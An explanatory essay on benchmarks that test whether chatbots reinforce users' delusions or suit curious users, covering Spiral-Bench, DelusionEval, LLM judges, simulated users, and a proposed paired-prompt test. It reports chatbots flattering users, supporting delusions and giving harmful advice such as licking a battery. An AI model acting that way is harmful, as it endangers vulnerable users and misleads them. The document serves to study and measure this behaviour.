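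An overall score is nearly useless for judging curiosity. The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the instructions for running the test, includes a sample run in which GPT-4o mini, a small older model, passed 70.3% of the prompts on style, 39.3% on doing the best work, and 62.2% overall. OpenAI later treated the curiosity rule as style guidance, so the style score presumably includes it, but a model could pass 70% of the style prompts and fail every one about curiosity. The sample run used one reply per prompt. The published results used 20, which reduces the effect of luck but adds no new situations.

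The method also suits some rules better than others. In one example, the developer has told the model to write one haiku per reply, and the user asks for three. A grader can check the reply by counting the haiku, but judging whether a remark about elliptical orbits was welcome requires knowing who was asking, which a short conversation may not reveal. OpenAI has since removed "Be curious" from its rules, so there is no reason to include it in a test based on the current text.

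### Conversations designed to go wrong

Other tests follow a conversation over many messages to see whether the assistant encourages a false idea. In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, one language model plays a trusting, suggestible user, another is the assistant under test, and a third labels the assistant's replies. The assistant gains credit for pushing back, calming the conversation, moving to safer topics and suggesting outside help. It loses credit for flattery, escalation, harmful advice, claims to be conscious and support for delusions.

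The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* gives the early results from 2025, based on 30 conversations of 20 turns each. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. One of DeepSeek's replies included advice to lick a battery to "ground the signal".

Some *Spiral-Bench* conversations begin with reasonable curiosity. In one opening message, the user asks what the brain's magnetic fields might be for, and in another, the user proposes a simple model of how opinions spread through a network. A good reply to either might not push back or suggest a safer topic, because the user has said nothing wrong or dangerous. *Spiral-Bench* can show that an assistant is dangerous for speculative users, but its scoring has no category for a useful objection, a new idea or a question that helps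 the user think. A dull assistant that never flatters anyone could therefore score very well.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests eight models on 16 fixed scripts, in each of which a user's delusion develops over 12 turns. Judges score each of the 1,536 replies for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and offering a safety intervention. The models are easy to compare because they all receive the same messages, but no reply can talk the scripted user out of the delusion.

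*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with real users instead of invented ones. The researchers collected transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually of about 20 messages. The model under test reads a conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score that reply for 16 behaviours, discard it, and move on to the user's next message in the original transcript. One of these behaviours, attributing grand significance to a user's ideas, matters a great deal for speculation.

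Every model tested behaved better than the original chatbots on four of the five groups of behaviour. Much of this improvement comes from the researchers choosing stretches of conversation where the chatbot had behaved badly, since a second attempt at an unusually bad moment tends to go better. Of the original replies scored for delusional behaviour, 86.2% showed it. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. That drop shows how large the selection effect is, so 50.3% is the fairer baseline for newer models such as GPT-5.4, at 15.6%.

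Moore and colleagues also gave the models more of the earlier conversation. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, though the effect on sycophancy was too small to distinguish from zero. Tests that stop after 20 messages may therefore underestimate the risk to someone who speculates for days. However, replaying transcripts can't show how a model's reply would have changed the conversation. Asking Brooks what it would mean for the number seven to change might have altered the rest of his conversation, but a model that did so would get no credit, because he wrote his next message in reply to ChatGPT.

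### How far to trust judges and simulated users

All these tests depend on an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores replies. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its labels with people's. Simple agreement can mislead, because two graders who both say "no" most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

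A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Moore and colleagues' judge matched people's majority labels 77.9% of the time. If chance would give 49%, kappa is (0.779 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57, the value they report.

A judge with that accuracy could still badly miscount a rare behaviour. Suppose 50 replies in 1,000 are flattering, and the judge classifies 78% of each kind correctly. It flags 39 of the flattering replies but also 209 of the others, so most of its flags are wrong. Moore and colleagues guarded against this by setting the judge's cutoffs to make its positive labels as reliable as possible, although this meant missing more cases.

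Human graders don't agree very well either. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reran part of *Spiral-Bench* with two research assistants and GPT-5 grading each reply. The two people's scores for particular behaviours correlated at 0.41, while each person's scores correlated with GPT-5's at about 0.5. This could be because GPT-5 makes fewer random errors. If each person's scores correlate at 0.64 with an ideal grader's, GPT-5's correlate at 0.79, and their errors are independent, then two people's scores will correlate at 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41, and a person's and GPT-5's at 0.64 × 0.79, or 0.51. But the errors may not be independent. For example, people and GPT-5 might all mistake a confident tone for insight, which would make their scores agree even where they are wrong.

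The two raters' scores agreed much more for some behaviours than for others. They correlated at 0.68 for referring the user to help, which is easy to recognise, but at only 0.22 for pushback and 0.21 for sycophancy. Pushback and sycophancy matter most when someone brings an assistant a theory of time, and encouraging a person is hard to distinguish from flattering them.

Judges may also favour replies for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their length, being read first, or resembling the judge's own writing. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 judge models on pairs of conversations in which one contained a single planted flaw. The judge had to choose the better conversation, find the worst reply in the other and name the type of flaw, so a lucky guess wasn't enough. The researchers caution that judges can be sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models follow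 their makers' published rules, included results from different judges, which helps show when a finding depends on the judge.

The simulated user can distort a test as much as the judge. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on *Spiral-Bench* but well with a different set of simulated people. Kirgis and colleagues reprint the instructions for the *Spiral-Bench* user, which must not end the conversation and must restart it if it stalls. When an assistant brings a discussion to a sensible close, the user therefore starts it again. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the simulated user kept chatting to ChatGPT while it reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital.

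*ToolTurns* (2026) evaluates the simulated user itself. A separate judge scores it on seven qualities, and the researchers also ran a blind study with people and compared its conversations with human-written ones. Fixed tests miss users whose intentions drift or conflict, so *TurnFlow* (2026) uses simulated users that react to what the model says. This matters for idle questions because a person may ask for one fact about the planets and become absorbed ten minutes later.

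A realistic user is little help if the assistant misreads them. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about the user during *Spiral-Bench* conversations. All the models grew more likely to assume that the user wanted emotional support and companionship as the conversations went on. Some of these users may have seemed lonely, but an assistant that assumed this about anyone who talked for long would comfort people who wanted to debate.

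Results also depend on how researchers access the model. Most use the API, a connection for software developers, because it is cheaper than typing into the product. Kirgis and colleagues tested both and found that GPT-4o scored 12.7 for negative behaviours through the API but 7.4 in ChatGPT. GPT-5, tested through the API, showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August 2025. By October the balance had reversed, though the model's name was the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* warns that scores in its older reports are generally not comparable with newer ones, because its graders and datasets change too.

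### A proposed test with paired prompts

None of the tests above measures whether an assistant can tell a user who wants an answer from one who wants to explore. The following proposal would. Researchers would write each question twice, with different cues about what the user wants:

- "My daughter just asked how the planets stay in orbit and dinner's getting cold. What do I tell her?"
- "How do the planets stay in orbit? I know it's gravity, but I'd have thought the Earth would slow down and fall in. I've been turning this over all evening."

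Safety researchers already use pairs in this way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test that matches harmless requests that sound dangerous with requests that are unsafe. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing fails part of the test.

Researchers need to check that people can recognize the cues. They could show each message to ten readers and keep a pair only if at least eight readers of each version identify what the user is meant to want. They should also vary the length of the messages, because if every curious user wrote three sentences, an assistant could pass by measuring length alone.

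A simulated user would then continue the conversation for a few messages, but could leave early. A reply would pass only if it met all five standards for that version.

| Measure | User wants an answer | User wants to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No false claims | No false claims |
| Calibration | States settled facts plainly | Separates settled facts from open questions |
| New ideas | At most one, in a sentence | At least one that bears on what the user said |
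| Room left for the user | Leaves nothing they need to work out | Leaves something specific to think about |
| Willingness to stop | Ends when the user says thanks | Follows the user's next question, and ends when they sign off |

To measure calibration on claims with known answers, researchers could ask the assistant for the probability that each claim is true and assign a penalty of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A confidence of 0.9 then gives a penalty of 0.01 when the claim is true and 0.81 when it is false. The formula can't be applied directly to a question such as whether numbers exist, because the answer isn't known. For such questions, researchers could apply it to checkable claims in the reply, such as what a particular philosopher argued, and have people judge whether the assistant presented a contested view as settled.

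Suppose there are 100 pairs and every assistant writes excellent replies of whichever kind it chooses. These invented results show what the test rewards.

| Assistant | "Answer" versions passed | "Explore" versions passed | All prompts passed | Pairs with both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Always explores | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | about 25 |
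| Reads the cues correctly 80% of the time | 80 | 80 | 80% | about 64 |

An assistant that always explores or always answers gets half of every pair right, and it can't raise its score by writing better explorations or answers. The last column assumes that mistakes on the two versions are independent. With only 100 pairs, a score of 64 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

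A short answer that leaves a line of inquiry open could weaken the test, because it might satisfy the parent and nearly satisfy the person who has been thinking all evening. The second message therefore includes a specific mistake, the idea that the Earth should slow down. A stock reply wouldn't mention that there is almost nothing in space to slow it, or leave the user to consider what would happen if there were.

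A high score would also not show how an assistant should behave by default. The pairs contain equal numbers of both kinds of user, but real conversations may not. If 90% of users want an answer, an assistant that always answers suits 90% of users, while one that reads the cues correctly 80% of the time suits only 80%. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately, so that a company can weight them by how common each kind of user is in its product.

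Researchers could add a version of each question with no cues. *BBQ* describes a similar test of social bias, in which each question appears once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. Either kind of reply to a bare "How do the planets stay in orbit?" could be right, so researchers would record which kind the assistant tends to give without scoring it.

The judge would need testing too. Following *RankJudge*, researchers could take replies that people had approved and add one flaw to each, such as a false statement about inertia or an offer to continue after the user has said goodnight. If the judge kept missing one kind of flaw, people would have to score replies on the corresponding measure themselves.

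A harder version of the test would change what the user wants partway through. The parent passes on the explanation, comes back after dinner and writes, "She asked why the moon doesn't fall down, and now I'm wondering too." The assistant had correctly judged that the parent was in a hurry, and now has to notice that they no longer are. Researchers could run the same exchange in the product people use, after several hundred messages of earlier conversation, to find out whether the assistant still notices the change.
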